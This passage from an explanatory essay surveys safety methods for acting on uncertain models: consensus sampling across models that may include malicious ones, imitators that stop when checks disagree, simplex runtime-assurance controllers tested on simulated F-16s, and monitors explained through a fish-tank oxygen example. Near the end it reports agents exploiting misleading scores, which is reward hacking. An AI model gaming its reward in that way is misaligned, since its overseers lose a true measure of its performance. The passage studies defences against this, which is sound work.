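*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a practical method based on a similar idea. The method uses several generative models, at least $s$ of which should be safe, though nobody has to know which. In each round, it draws an answer from a random model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give that answer, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. If it accepts no answer in $R$ rounds, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. With five models and $s = 3$, if three models each have a risk of one in a million, ten rounds give a risk of at most one in 100,000, even if the other two are malicious.

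The method often abstains when the models seldom agree. With ten rounds, it abstains 35% of the time if each round has a 10% chance of success, and 99% of the time if that chance is only 0.1%. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the method gives no protection when all the models are unsafe on the same request.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an imitator that moves to an environment with different dynamics. It has an expert's actions from the old environment, but in the new one it sees only the situations the expert passed through. It picks one policy to follow and a few others to act as checks, all from the policies that fit the old data, and stops as soon as one of the checks would act differently. The method does not limit how much the dynamics may change, but it needs recordings of the expert in the new environment and a set of policies that contains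 the expert's or one close to it. With a million candidate policies, about two million recordings from each environment are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the imitator stops in at most 10% of runs in the old environment. The same number limits its extra loss before stopping in the new environment to 10% of the maximum.

Recordings of an expert show only what the expert tried. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) lets an agent ask a mentor whenever a situation is unfamiliar. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) proves that an agent that can abstain but has nobody to ask has no safe way to learn which actions are worth taking if every situation is far from the familiar ones.

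### Short horizons and a way back

A planner can also act on an uncertain model for a short time and check the results before continuing. If the error rate is one in a thousand per step, the bound $(1-\epsilon)^n$ is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. Dividing the thousand steps into a hundred ten-step plans leaves the bound at 37% ($0.99^{100}$) unless something catches errors between plans. If a monitor catches 99% of errors in time for the system to recover, the bound for a thousand steps rises to 99%.

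Control engineers call this runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the *simplex architecture*, in which an advanced but not fully verified controller normally runs the system. When a monitor predicts an imminent violation of the safety rules, it switches to a simpler backup controller. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent the violation.

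Traditional designs need a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the backup adds further commands meant to bring the system to a state where it can stay safely forever. For a car, this could mean pulling over and stopping. A decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe under every disturbance the model allows, the module stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, the module discards the proposal and continues with the sequence it stored one step earlier.

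A system that starts with a safe stored sequence therefore always has one, whatever the two controllers do. The tests used simulated F-16 fighters flying towards one another, with neural networks as the backup. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the smallest gap was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the smallest gap with the module was 1,500.5 feet.

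The proof still assumes that the model allows everything that can really happen during the proposed command and the backup sequence, but the model doesn't have to cover the rest of the advanced controller's plan. For the fish farm, that could mean a sound model of the next few hours in the tank instead of the whole season.

### Detecting an error in time

A backup helps only if the system can detect an error and recover before the harm occurs. Suppose a fish tank has 8 milligrams of oxygen per litre, and the fish die if it falls below 3. The farm's models predict that a new feeding plan will lower the oxygen by at most 0.5 milligrams per litre an hour, but it actually falls by 2, so the fish will die after two and a half hours. The backup is an aerator that takes an hour to start working, so the farm has to detect the error and turn it on within an hour and a half.

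Two of the monitors below compare readings with the models' predictions and raise the alarm if the oxygen is more than 0.5 below the lowest predicted level. The third measures continuously, but uses the models to calculate how long it can safely wait.

| Monitor | Time of alarm | Oxygen when the aerator starts |
|---|---|---|
| Compares every 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 |
| Compares every 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 |
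| Waits for the last moment that the models consider safe | 2 hours 15 minutes | 1.5 |

Only the 30-minute monitor saves the fish. Its first oxygen reading is 7.0, below the lowest predicted level of 7.75. The third monitor fails despite measuring constantly, because its models predict a loss of only 0.5 while the aerator starts, so it doesn't act until the level is 3.5. A decision module that checked the backup against the same models would make the same mistake. With a model that allowed a fall of 2 an hour, the third monitor would act at 5.

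### Variables that nobody measures

None of these monitors would detect a toxin in the feed if the temperature, oxygen and the fish's appetite stayed normal until the fish died. As with the two worlds that produce the same records, no calculation on the readings before then could tell a toxic additive from a harmless one. A monitor that gives a false alarm on 1% of days with the harmless additive would also give an alarm on only 1% of days with the toxic one until the fish died.

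Another measurement might fix this, but a better algorithm can't. The farm could test samples of liver tissue, or keep its isolated trial tank 60 days ahead of the others as an early warning. The trial tank would reveal a toxin that kills within 60 days, without anyone having to guess which chemical to look for.

### The price in performance

Methods that stay close to people's behaviour give up the plans that people would hardly ever choose. Carey tested quantilizers on a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a misleading score. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the real objective. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation only with the robot, at $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, even though pinball was the only task where the theoretical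 guarantee applied.

Adjusting a penalty's strength may not solve the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference policy limits performance, while a looser penalty lets the agent exploit errors in its reward. In the experiments of *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), the best policy was far from the safe one, and often no penalty strength both prevented exploitation and kept the gains.

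Pessimistic scores can make a relative-entropy penalty unnecessary if they are low where an ordinary reward model would score too high. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty greatly improved language models trained on an ordinary reward model but made those trained on a pessimistic one worse.

Imitators that decline to act give up time, and need a person whenever the task can't wait. Backup controllers can give up much less. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if all its commands leave a way back to safety and the other two components work perfectly. In a simulation with four aircraft, the neural networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The black-box design let them fly more direct routes, with a smallest gap of 1,600 feet.

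The safety margin has to be larger when the model has to allow for more possibilities. If the oxygen could fall by 2 an hour, the farm has to keep it above 5 instead of 3.5, and may need to stock fewer fish. Some useful actions, such as releasing a new species into a lake, can't be undone. The decision module can approve them only if its model shows that everything that follows is safe, so the model again has to cover the whole future.
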